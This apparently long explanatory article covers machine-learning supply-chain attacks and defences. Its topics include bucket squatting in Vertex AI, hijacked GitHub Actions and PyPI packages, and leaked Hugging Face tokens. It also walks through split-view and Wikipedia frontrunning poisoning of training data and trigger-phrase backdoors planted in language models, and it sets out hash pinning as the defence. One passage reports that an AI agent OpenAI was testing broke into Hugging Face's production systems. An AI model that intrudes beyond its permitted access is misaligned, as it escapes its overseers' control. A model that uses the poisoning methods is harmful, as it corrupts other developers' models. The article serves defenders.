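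When a developer uploads a model with this library, the library first copies the files to a storage bucket, and Google's servers then read them from there. If the developer hadn't chosen a bucket, the affected versions built a name from the project's ID and the data centre's region. The library created a bucket with that name if none existed, but it never checked who owned an existing one. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so an attacker who knew the project ID, which is often public, could create the bucket first and set its permissions to accept the victim's upload.

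The victim's library would then upload the model to the attacker's bucket without an error. In Hadad's test, an automated function replaced the file about 1.4 seconds after the upload, before Google's servers read it at about 2.5 seconds. The replacement was a pickled model that ran code when loaded. This code obtained an access token that could read other models in the same Google-managed project, including a complete set of trained weights.

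The attack worked only if the project had no default bucket in that region, as is normal for a team using Vertex AI there for the first time. The Hacker News reports that Unit 42 saw no real attackers using the flaw.

Hadad found the flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0, the latest at the time of testing. Google's first fix, released in version 1.144.0 on 31 March 2026, added a random value to the bucket name so that outsiders couldn't predict it. Version 1.148.0, released on 15 April, completed the fix by checking that the bucket belongs to the user's project. Hadad recommends version 1.148.0 or later. The flaw was in software that customers run, so a company has to update the library everywhere it runs, including in notebooks and automated training jobs.

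This flaw is easy to confuse with CVE-2026-2473, a publicly catalogued vulnerability that also involves predictable bucket names in Vertex AI. OSV's *CVE-2026-2473* (2026) describes a flaw in Vertex AI Experiments, a separate feature, that affected versions from 1.21.0 up to but not including 1.133.0. According to the February 2026 entry, customers don't need to do anything, but that advice doesn't apply to the upload flaw, which had no CVE number when The Hacker News reported on it in June.

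Pinning downloads would not have protected the victim of the upload flaw. A pin helps someone who is about to load a file and knows which bytes to expect, but here the developer was uploading the correct file. The attacker then replaced it, and Google's servers loaded the replacement from a bucket they identified by name. A hash could have helped only if the developer's library had computed it before the upload and sent it to Google by a separate route, and Google's servers had then compared it with the file they read. Even then, the attacker would still have received a copy of the private model. Checking the bucket's owner before the upload prevents both the substitution and the leak.

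Cloud providers can also change the naming rules. On 12 March 2026, AWS's *Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets* (2026) announced that customers could create buckets in a namespace reserved for their own account. Nobody else can create a bucket there, so outsiders can't register a predictable name in advance or claim a deleted one. This protects only customers who choose the option, because the shared namespace is still the default, although heise online's *AWS S3* reported that the change ends bucket squatting for new buckets. AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets* warns that other accounts can re-create deleted names in the shared namespace, and that customers should not rely on naming conventions for security checks. The option also doesn't protect addresses in old code and documentation, which still point to the shared namespace.

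## When the publisher or the host is compromised

A name can start returning malicious files while its rightful owner still holds it. Someone who steals the publisher's password or access token (a string of characters that lets a program act for an account) can upload files and move tags as the publisher would. The publisher may also decide to harm its own users. Anyone who runs the host or breaks into its servers can choose what it sends in response to any request.

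On an honest host, a malicious publisher or someone with stolen credentials can add commits, move branches and tags, and delete things, but can't change what an existing commit hash returns. Someone who controls the host can also change what that hash returns. The attacks documented in most detail used stolen credentials and targeted software, not weights.

### The tj-actions attack of March 2025

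The script tj-actions/changed-files, whose moved tags came up earlier, lists the files that a change to a project affects. It is an action, GitHub's term for a reusable piece of automation. Developers put actions into workflows, which GitHub runs when, for example, someone proposes a change. A workflow usually refers to this action by a tag, as in `tj-actions/changed-files@v45`, and GitHub looks up the tag again on every run. Many workflows also hold secrets, such as tokens for publishing packages or passwords for cloud services.

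According to Unit 42, the attacker already had a GitHub token with write permission for the repository. The attacker wrote a malicious commit and disguised it as the work of renovate[bot], a program that keeps a project's dependencies up to date. The commit then went into a pull request (a proposed set of changes) from the real bot, and the project merged the request automatically. The attacker then overwrote the existing tags to point to the malicious commit.

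CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, suggests that an earlier attack made this one possible. That attack compromised another action, reviewdog/action-setup, for just under two hours on 11 March. Secrets stolen through one action can give an attacker write access to another.

The malicious code searched the memory of the program running the workflow, collected any secrets it found and printed them in the workflow's log. In public projects, anyone could read that log. CISA warned developers that the secrets might not be obvious there, because the code could encode them twice in base64, a text format that anyone can decode.

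Rapaport and colleagues found a record of the attack in zendesk/changed-files, a copy of the repository that Software Heritage had archived before and after the attack. On 14 March 2025, 346 tags in the copy moved to the same malicious commit. At least 340 of them had not moved for at least 148 days. *CVE-2025-30066 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), lists the affected tags as v1 through v45.0.7. A team that had stayed on an old release because it had worked well for months received the same malicious code as a team on the newest one.

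Workflows that used a tag ran the malicious code the next time they started, while those that used the full hash of an original commit kept running the original code. However, a developer who looked up `v45` during the attack and saved the resulting hash would have pinned the malicious commit.

According to a copy of GitHub's advisory on Ecosyste.ms, the attack affected more than 23,000 repositories. That figure is probably closer to the number that used the action than to the number that leaked secrets, since a repository leaked secrets only if its workflow ran during the attack and had secrets to expose.

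### Trivy and the Python packages

A year later, attackers used the same method on Trivy, an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security. Many projects run Trivy in their workflows through an action called trivy-action. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February 2026, when a misconfigured workflow let the attackers extract a privileged token. The Trivy team disclosed that incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some that still worked.

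On 19 March, the attackers used the remaining access to move 76 of trivy-action's 77 version tags and all seven tags of a companion action, setup-trivy. They also published a malicious version of the scanner itself. GCVE's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) reports that the exposure lasted about three hours for the scanner and about twelve for trivy-action.

The attackers made each moved tag look normal. They started from the newest genuine files and replaced one script. They copied the author, dates and message of the commit the tag had previously pointed to, so the project's history seemed to show the original release. The replacement script stole credentials and then ran the usual scan, so users saw the results they expected. An investigator could still spot the forgery because some commits were dated 2021 but came directly after a commit from March 2026. The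 forged commits also lacked the signatures that GitHub had put on the originals.

One tag, 0.35.0, did not move, and Aqua Security gives two explanations, which may both be true. One is that the tag already pointed to the commit the attackers were building on, so replacing it would have gained them little and might have drawn attention. The other is that GitHub's immutable releases protected it, which is also the explanation in the advisory text that Docker republished.

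GitHub's release page also displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned tags. Aqua Security suspects that the attackers moved the tags before publishing immutable releases from them. If so, GitHub's rule worked as designed and locked the malicious versions in place. The badge guarantees only that a release has not changed since someone locked it, and that person may have been an attacker.

Pinning to a full commit hash protected most users who did so, but not all. Until 9 April 2025, trivy-action called setup-trivy by a tag. According to the text on Docker's site, a workflow pinned to a commit from before that date got a safe copy of trivy-action, but that copy fetched the malicious setup-trivy if the workflow ran while setup-trivy's tags were compromised.

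The theft soon affected machine learning software. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use language models from many providers through one interface, and its developers ran Trivy in their automated checks. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the attack on LiteLLM to a token exposed through Trivy. On 24 March, the attackers used the token to publish two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to a campaign that also affected packages on npm, the security scanner Checkmarx KICS and, on 27 March, the Python package telnyx.

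The attackers uploaded the LiteLLM files directly to PyPI and did not change the source code on GitHub, so a developer who reviewed the code there would have found nothing wrong. During those 40 minutes, anyone who ran `pip install litellm` without a version number could receive a malicious version, as could anyone who installed a tool that did not pin its LiteLLM version. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because its developers had pinned its dependencies.

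The attackers published new versions of LiteLLM without changing existing ones, and the unversioned name moved to the new versions as it would for any release. An exact version number was therefore enough protection here, although the attackers could have bypassed it by adding a malicious file to an old release, which PyPI then allowed. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a July 2026 post by PyPI's Seth Larson, quoted in Willison (2026). Larson wrote that, as far as PyPI knew, no attacker had added malicious files to old releases.

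Another machine learning package, PyTorch Lightning, which developers use to organise training code, was attacked on 30 April 2026. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* reports that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 appeared after someone took over the publisher's account, and that version 2.6.1 was clean. The new versions stole developers' credentials and used them to publish more infected packages. The developer's advisory, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38407 · Pypi · Pytorch-Lightning* (2026), confirmed the malicious code but did not yet give a cause.

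These attacks targeted code and credentials, but they could also be a first step towards replacing weights. A machine that trains models often stores a token for uploading them to a hub, and malware that collects every secret on the machine will collect that token too.

### Write tokens and the conversion bot at Hugging Face

Attackers don't always need malware to get such a token. In late 2023, the security company Lasso Security searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face for access tokens that developers had accidentally left there. It found more than 1,600 working Hugging Face tokens, 655 of which allowed changes to repositories. Some gave write access to the organisations behind Llama, BLOOM and Pythia, three well-known families of open language models. With one of those tokens, an attacker could have replaced the weights on `main` under a name that users trusted. Lasso reported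 the tokens so that their owners could revoke them. Its search did not show whether anyone had misused them.

In early 2024, the security company HiddenLayer described a different route, through a Hugging Face service meant to make models safer. The service converted pickled weights to safetensors, and a bot offered the converted file to the model's owner in a pull request. The service had to load each pickle file to convert it, and HiddenLayer showed that code in a malicious file could have obtained the bot's token. An attacker with that token could have posed as the bot, which publishers were used to trusting, and sent altered weights to other repositories.

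An owner still had to accept the pull request before `main` changed, and a consumer pinned to an earlier commit would have kept the earlier files. But a consumer who moved the pin to get the new safetensors file would have received whatever the bot had uploaded. Someone who accepts a conversion can check for altered weights by loading the original and converted files in an isolated environment and comparing them. PyTorch's restricted loading should also block the simplest form of the attack if the conversion software uses it.

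Hugging Face tightened its token handling later in 2024, after it detected unauthorised access to secrets stored in Spaces, its service for hosting small applications. Dataconomy (2024) reports that the company revoked the affected tokens and advised users to switch to fine-grained ones, which an owner can restrict to particular repositories and actions. Hugging Face also removed tokens belonging to whole organisations that could not be traced to one person. A stolen fine-grained token exposes fewer repositories, but if it allows uploads to a popular model, the thief can still replace that model's weights on `main`.

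### When the publisher is the attacker

Better tokens do not protect against a publisher who wants to cause harm. In January 2022, the maintainer of colors, a widely used npm package for formatting text, published a version that printed garbled characters in an endless loop. Projects that automatically accepted new versions broke, while those pinned to an earlier version kept working because npm did not allow even the maintainer to replace a published version.

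A pin made before the change works equally well against a thief and a malicious publisher, because both need the user to accept a new version. Other defences work less well against the publisher. A company whose token has been stolen will usually try to regain control and warn its users, as Aqua Security did, but a malicious publisher has no reason to do either. It can also wait until a model is popular before changing it, or train unwanted behaviour into the first release, in which case even the earliest pin refers to a malicious file.

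An attacker can also gain publishing rights legitimately. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to xz, a compression tool included in most Linux systems, for about two years and became one of its maintainers. In 2024, a developer found a backdoor in two releases that Jia Tan had prepared. The attacker did not need to steal credentials, and the project's access controls worked correctly, because Jia Tan was a maintainer.

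### What the July 2026 intrusion changed

In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. The company also checked its container images and the software packages it publishes, and found them clean.

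Hugging Face later published a more detailed reconstruction. In its summary, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the company reported that the only customer content accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the agent's test, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected. By the company's account, then, the intruder read some datasets but did not change any published model or dataset.

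This account is fairly strong evidence, because Hugging Face had its own logs and recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions. But the company was investigating itself, and its account covers only the actions it recovered. Users who had saved content hashes before July could check those files without relying on the investigation, while those who had always loaded models by name had nothing independent to compare them with.

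### Which pins work against which attacker

A developer can use a pin in two ways, which offer different protection against a compromised host. With a host-resolved pin, the client sends the host a commit hash and accepts the files that come back. With a client-checked pin, the client also computes the hash of the files it received and rejects them if it doesn't match the hash the developer saved. The table covers only pins that the developer made from good files before the attack.

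| Attacker | Load by branch or tag | Host-resolved pin | Client-checked pin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with the publisher's credentials | Attacker's files | Original files, or an error if the thief deletes them | Original files or an error |
| Publisher who turns malicious | Attacker's files | Original files, or an error if the publisher deletes them | Original files or an error |
| Someone who controls the host | Whatever the attacker sends | Whatever the attacker sends | Original files or an error |

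A host-resolved pin works against the thief and the malicious publisher because the host still looks up the commit correctly. An attacker who controls the host can answer a request for a particular commit with altered weights, and can do so for one customer while everyone else gets the originals. The same applies to a mirror, a separate server that offers copies of a hub's files, because the client is trusting the mirror's operator to look up the commit.

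A client-checked pin works only if the expected hash comes from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, such as the developer's own code, because a dishonest host can display a hash that matches its altered file.

Nix, a tool for building software from exactly specified sources, works this way. Its package definitions store the expected hash of each source, and Nix checks the download against that hash. Rapaport and colleagues looked for Nix packages that referred to altered tags and tried to build them without Nix's saved copies. Seven failed, four because the tag was gone and three because the downloaded source no longer matched the stored hash. Altered tags caused these failures, but the hash check would also have rejected a wrong source from a dishonest host.

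Commit hashes are less reliable for blocking known malicious versions. *Git Hash Chain Malleability* (Ginesin, 2026) shows that someone can turn a signed commit into another with the same files, a valid signature and a different hash. This works because Git includes the signature when it computes the commit hash, and many signatures can be written in more than one valid way. In ECDSA, a common signature method, a signature is a pair of numbers (r, s). Anyone can replace s with n − s, where n is a public constant, and the signature remains valid for the same message. This doesn't require the signer's private key.

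The new commit doesn't affect an existing pin, which still refers to the original hash. But a host that blocks a malicious commit only by its hash won't block the copy. An attacker who doesn't need to preserve a signature can get a new hash even more easily, by editing the commit message. To block the files themselves, the host has to compare their contents.

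## Datasets published as lists of web addresses

Some dataset repositories hold web addresses instead of the data itself. Pinning such a repository to a full commit hash fixes the list of addresses, but each address is a mutable name, and whoever controls the website decides what the address returns. A developer who pins the commit can therefore still train on images that a stranger uploaded after it.

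Many of the largest public collections of captioned images are published as lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, published by the German non-profit LAION, has about five billion entries, each with the address of an image and a caption. Developers use captioned images to train image generators and models like CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a piece of text.

Size is one reason for publishing only the list. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduced a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to DataComp's download instructions, the links and captions take up 3 TB and the images 450 TB. Copyright is another reason. DataComp offers its list under an open licence, but the images remain under their own copyrights. Curators (the people who compile a dataset) may also not want to keep copies of strangers' photographs.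 With a list, people who download the dataset later don't receive pictures that their owners have taken down.

The curator normally downloads each image once to check it, then publishes its address uᵢ and caption cᵢ. For LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, an image passed the check only if its CLIP similarity score with the caption was above 0.28. The curator checked r(uᵢ, t), but someone who downloads the dataset at a later time t′ trains on r(uᵢ, t′). If the image has changed by then, they train on an image the curator did not check.

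### Buying part of a dataset

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how cheaply an attacker could exploit this gap. Poisoning means putting harmful examples into training data, and they call this kind split-view poisoning because the curator and the trainer see different data. As with abandoned storage buckets, a stranger can register an expired domain and answer requests for the images that used to be there, without having to break into a website.

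The researchers took ten datasets and looked up every domain in them from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups reported that it did not exist. They then checked whether a registrar was selling it, leaving out names that resellers already held. They ranked the available domains by listed images per dollar of purchase price and worked down the ranking until they had spent an imaginary budget of $1,000.

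The table gives their results. The last column multiplies each dataset's size by the purchasable share, so it is approximate.

| Dataset | Year | Images listed | On expired domains | Purchasable for $1,000 | Purchasable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 million | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 230,000 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 million | 0.55% | at least 0.02% | 450,000 |
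| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 million | 0.37% | at least 0.02% | 250,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 200,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | 14,000 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | 4,400 |
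| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 million | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | 600 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 million | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | 190 |

More of the domains in older lists have expired, so an attacker can buy control of a larger share of their images. But $1,000 buys control of far more images in recent lists because they are much longer. If the damage depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share, the large recent datasets are more exposed.

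The researchers also found that, at July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought domains hosting 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M. For LAION-400M, that is 408 million × 0.0001, or 40,800 images, at about 680 images per dollar. If a domain costs $12 a year, $60 buys five, so they would have to host an average of about 8,000 listed images each. The full $1,000 buys about 204,000 images, or 204 per dollar. The number of images per dollar falls because the attacker first buys the domains with the most images for their price.

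A new list is not safe either. Carlini and colleagues found that on the day COYO-700M was released, 30 August 2022, an attacker could already control 0.1% of it by buying expired domains for less than $1,000. Those domains had expired during the nearly one year it took the curators to collect the images.

### Who would have downloaded the replacements

New owners of these domains can harm only people who download the images after the purchase. To find out how many people were still downloading them, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset, three that hosted many listed images and three chosen at random. They recorded every request to these domains for twelve months, starting in August 2022. They answered each image request with a "not found" error, so they did not poison anyone's data.

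The server received about 15 million requests a month, many from search engines and other automated visitors. To identify real dataset downloads, the researchers counted only network addresses that met two conditions. An address had to request at least 90% of a dataset's images on the researchers' six domains, including at least one from each domain. At least half of its requests to those domains also had to be for images in that dataset. For CC3M, 64 of 2,401 network addresses met both conditions.

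They counted at least 29 downloads of CC3M a month, 10 of LAION-400M, 7 of LAION-2B-en and 5 of COYO-700M. Over six months, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads across the ten datasets. This is probably an undercount, because their method would miss a team that spreads the work over many machines or anyone downloading a subset. Subsets of the largest lists are common. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en.

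Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used the attack, by searching CC3M and LAION-400M for domains that had changed hands and now returned different images. In CC3M they found one, which belonged to a reseller and returned an advertisement for every image. They found none in LAION-400M, but could inspect only a few thousand of the domains whose images had changed, out of more than four million. The search could have missed an attacker who replaced a few hundred images on a small site, and it covers nothing after 2022.

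### Editing Wikipedia just before the snapshot

A split-view attacker has to control an address for as long as people might download from it. Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit a page, but other editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia also asks developers to use its regular snapshots instead of crawling the live site. A malicious edit can therefore stay in the training data permanently if a snapshot captures it before an editor undoes it. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning.

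The attacker needs to know when the snapshot program will reach a particular article. In 2022, Wikipedia archived its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in order, and the whole job took nearly a day. Wikipedia published the start time, and the pace hardly varied from one snapshot to the next. If the previous snapshot started at s and reached article i at time pᵢ, and the new one starts at S, the predicted time is

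S + (pᵢ − s).

Wikipedia doesn't publish pᵢ, but the attacker can estimate it by checking which edits appear in the previous snapshot. The researchers estimated conservatively that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour of the snapshot on average. About 32% of the reversals they examined took longer than an hour.

An edit fails if it comes after the snapshot, or if it comes so early that someone undoes it first. The researchers gave each article a score of zero if the edit might be too late, and otherwise one minus the probability that an editor would reverse it before the snapshot. They averaged the scores over all articles for different lead times. The highest average was 0.065, so they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia.

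That figure is more useful as the chance that one well-timed edit to an average article ends up in the snapshot than as the share of the snapshot an attacker could poison. Poisoning that share would require editing every article once at the best moment, which Wikipedia's limits on editing and its blocks on abusive accounts would prevent. An attacker can improve the odds by choosing articles that few people watch or by repeating an edit after someone reverses it. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of those editions were easier to poison than the English one. The researchers based all of these numbers on past editing records and made no edits themselves.

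A hash of the snapshot doesn't help, because the bad edit is already in the file when Wikipedia computes the hash. A trainer who checks it will confirm only that the file is the official snapshot. Wikipedia therefore has to act before it publishes. If it visited articles in random order over 24 hours, and editors needed 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, a malicious edit at a random time would miss the snapshot in about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of cases. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections trusted editors made in that time. In the English records, editors had undone about 50% of the reversed edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so about 10% would remain after a day, compared with 50% after five minutes. Neither method would catch a subtle change that no editor notices.

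### How much poison is enough

Both attacks reach a very small part of a dataset, so the rest of the data might outweigh it. Carlini and colleagues tested this for images by training a CLIP model on their own copy of LAION-400M after replacing some of the images, all of them on domains that an attacker could buy within the $1,000 budget.

A domain's new owner can't change the captions, which are part of the published list, so the researchers chose entries by their captions. To make the model mistake a particular picture for an apple, they found 1,000 entries whose captions mentioned apples and replaced each entry's picture with that one. They did the same for nine other pictures and labels. With 1,000 replacements each, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the trained model gave the wrong label to six of the ten pictures. In a second test, they paired harmless pictures with captions marked as unsafe,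 and a filter built on the model then classified nine out of ten of them as sexual or otherwise unsafe.

The $60 purchase in LAION-400M would include about forty times as many images as are needed for one of these targets. But fewer than 1,000 of them might have suitable captions, so the cheapest purchase may not be enough for every purpose.

For text, the best evidence comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). As is usual, they gave larger models more text, from about 6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) for the smallest to 260 billion for the largest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data.

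Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains the trigger. In this case, the behaviour was producing gibberish after the phrase. The researchers compared the perplexity of the output, roughly how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

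With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 for every size of model, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's, but training on more than twenty times as much clean text made almost no difference. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests after a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

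These results undermine official advice to add clean training data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples. The advice appears in *AI Data Security* (May 2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that a larger clean dataset gave little protection when the poison was spread through it. They also found that further training on clean data alone weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, but the effect varied with how they had mixed in the poison.

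Souly and colleagues did not show that 250 documents could compromise a finished commercial model. They did not give their pretrained models the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on whether backdoors survive that training as inconclusive. Their largest model was also small by commercial standards. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that makes a model insert a security flaw into certain programs might need many more examples. The researchers also placed the documents directly in the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past filters that might well remove pages of random tokens.

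Getting the documents into a Wikipedia snapshot is hard. If each edit has a 6.5% chance of reaching the snapshot, an attacker needs about 3,850 edits to expect 250 successes, and an edit usually changes only part of an article. Thousands of strange edits in one day would attract attention. A split-view attacker has an easier task, because nobody reviews what someone who buys an expired domain puts on it.

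### A hash for every image

To prevent split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues propose adding a third item to each entry, the hash hᵢ of the image the curator saw. This makes each entry a client-checked pin, and the trainer's software discards any image that doesn't match its hash. If the trainer also pins the list, a new owner of one of the domains can remove that domain's images but can't replace them.

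Reviewers of the 2024 conference version objected that the attack works only where this standard protection is missing, so it reveals no new weakness. The researchers replied that the protection was missing from every large dataset of the previous decade. They compared the situation to other well-known software flaws that remain dangerous because many developers don't use the available fix. Both points are fair. The defence is old and blocks the attack, but it imposes a burden that ordinary file checks don't.

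Hash checks also reject images that have changed harmlessly. Websites resize, recompress and crop pictures or upload sharper versions, and any of these changes the file's hash. Carlini and colleagues compared the original files from a 2018 download of CC3M with a new download in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Enforcing the check would discard 62% of the images that could still be downloaded and leave a third of the original dataset.

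The researchers don't report how many of the 1.8 million changed images still looked the same. Some may have been placeholders or unrelated pictures that a trainer would want to discard. The researchers' comparison of LAION-400M suggests that a dataset can also change substantially soon after release. They measured similarity with CLIP, which should be less sensitive than a hash to small differences in the file, and about 175 million of the 408 million images fell below a similarity of 0.99 out of 1 within roughly five months of release. That threshold is strict, so this count too probably includes many pictures that a person would call unchanged.

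The protection a hash offers also depends on when the curator computed it. A hash computed during collection identifies the image that the curator filtered, but one added to an old list later may identify an attacker's replacement, like a pin made during the tj-actions attack. Carlini and colleagues mention that nobody saved the original files of LAION-400M, so at least some of the hashes now available for it may come from a later download.

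### Perceptual hashes and hosted copies

A perceptual hash is a short value computed from how an image looks, so a resized copy gets the same or a similar value. COYO-700M includes one, called pHash, for each image. Checking downloads against it would keep many of the pictures that an exact check rejects, and would still detect an ordinary advertisement or error page that had replaced the original image.

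A perceptual hash isn't a reliable defence against an attacker, who can read the expected value in the published list and adjust a poisoned image until it matches. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) describes, for a different purpose, how to give a picture a chosen hash through small changes that leave it looking much the same to a person. The technique works especially well against hashes computed by neural networks, such as Apple's NeuralHash. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with an exact hash like SHA-256.

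Perceptual hashes could still help a curator maintain a list. The curator could periodically download the images again, accept exact matches automatically and use perceptual hashes to sort the rest into likely re-encodings and obvious replacements. After checking the changed images, the curator could publish new exact hashes. The NSA and its partners recommend that curators download the data periodically and remove or flag anything that has changed. For billions of images, most of the checking would have to be automatic, so an image designed to fool the automatic check could get through.

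Hosting the images avoids the problem of harmless changes, because the curator distributes the same files that passed the original checks. YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million photos and videos, works this way. With hosted images, a trainer can verify a few thousand large archive files instead of billions of separate images and doesn't lose pictures when websites change. For most web-scale collections, though, hosting brings the costs and the copyright and privacy problems that led curators to publish links instead.

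A company can get part of the benefit by downloading the images on a list once, keeping them and recording their hashes. All its later training runs will then use the same data. If the list has no hashes, the first download is still unprotected, and the company may keep a poisoned image. Downloading once is much better than downloading the images again for every project, because each new download gives attackers another chance.

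### Which lists include hashes and which tools check them

After hearing from the researchers, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets (CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B) published SHA-256 hashes of the images. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes. LAION-5B had earlier come with hashes of the address and caption text, which look like image hashes in a data file but don't protect the image. MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, released in 2023 after the first version of the paper, still came without image hashes.

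Publishing the hashes doesn't help if the download software doesn't check them. The researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each of two datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, and found only one script per dataset that could check the hashes. The PubFig script required users to run a separate program after the download to do this.

Most people use img2dataset for the larger lists. About three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains appeared to come from this tool, so the researchers added a hash check to it. The check is still off by default in version 1.47.0. To turn it on, a user has to set `verify_hash` to the column that contains the hashes and the type of hash used. The documentation describes the check as an option for people who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the rejected images are still good.

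The default settings can give a false impression of safety. The tool computes a SHA-256 hash of each downloaded image and stores it with the caption, but it checks the hash only if the user turns on `verify_hash`. By default it also resizes each image and saves it as a new JPEG, so the recorded hash of the original download won't match the file on disk. A team that wants to detect later tampering with its own copy has to hash the saved files separately.

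DataComp also downloads its images with img2dataset. Its instructions don't mention a hash check, though its download script may include one. Competitors choose a subset of the pool and share it as a list of the entries' 128-bit identifiers. Without a check on the images themselves, two teams that use the same list a year apart can train on different pictures, which can make a comparison between them unfair even if nobody has attacked the data.

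A sensible default for these tools would be to check hashes whenever a list includes them and to report how many images failed. Users who saw that number and needed the extra images could then turn the check off. At present, someone who follows the basic example gets the larger and less secure dataset without choosing it.

The voluntary 2025 guidance recommends that curators attach a hash to every item and that trainers discard any item that doesn't match its hash. It repeats Carlini and colleagues' $60 and $1,000 costs and their 6.5% estimate for Wikipedia, so it adds official support for their defences but no new measurements.

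The agencies acknowledge that none of this works for raw web crawls, where no curator has examined the pages and there is no trusted original to hash. They suggest accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would make an attack more expensive, but it would also remove most unusual material. An attacker with several cheap domains could still copy the pair to all of them. The agencies advise organisations that can't examine the data properly not to use web-crawled datasets until there are better ways to establish trust. Few developers of large language models could follow that advice, because crawled pages make up much of their training text.

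## What a content hash guarantees

A client-checked pin protects against thieves, malicious publishers and dishonest hosts only if a short argument holds. Let H be a hash function such as SHA-256, b the file the developer intends to use, h the hash in the developer's records and b′ the file the client is about to load. The argument has three premises:

1. The recorded hash came from the intended file, so h = H(b).
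2. Nobody can produce a different file with the same hash.
3. The client computes H(b′) before using the file and stops unless the result equals h.

It follows that b′ = b. The reasoning is valid, so to substitute different bytes, an attacker has to make one of the premises false. This establishes only integrity, meaning that the developer gets the intended bytes. It doesn't establish who wrote them or what they do.

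### Where the recorded hash came from

The first premise depends on how the developer obtained the hash, so cryptography cannot enforce it. For example, a pin made during the tj-actions attack could have recorded a malicious commit. Computing the hash from the files the team tested is safer than copying it from the download page.

GitHub's handling of forks makes it easier to record the wrong hash. A fork is a copy of a repository under another account, and anyone can fork a public project. GitHub stores a project and its forks together, so a commit pushed to a fork also resolves under the original repository's name. An attacker can fork a popular project, add malicious code and refer to it by the original project's name and the new commit's full 40-character hash, even though the project's maintainers never accepted the commit. Security researchers call this an imposter commit. GitHub displays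 a warning on the commit's page, but a build tool that downloads the code directly doesn't load that page.

The attacker still has to get the hash into the victim's code, for example by proposing a change and claiming that it updates a pin to the latest release. A reviewer can't tell from the 40-character hash which account the commit came from. Existing pins are unaffected. Before saving a new pin, a developer should check that the commit is in the history of a branch or tag in the original repository.

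Pull requests create a similar problem on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* explains that people who can't change a repository can upload files to it through a pull request. The files go to a reference such as `refs/pr/104`, and others can download them under the original repository's name by giving that reference as the revision. Commits in a pull request also have hashes, so a pin to one should look the same as a pin to the publisher's own work. A commit outside `main` isn't necessarily suspicious, though, since the same guide shows a publisher creating the tag `v1.0` from a pull request.

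### Second preimages and collisions

The second premise can't be literally true because there are more possible files than hash values, so some files must share a hash. The difficulty of finding such files protects the developer, and that difficulty depends on how much freedom the attacker has.

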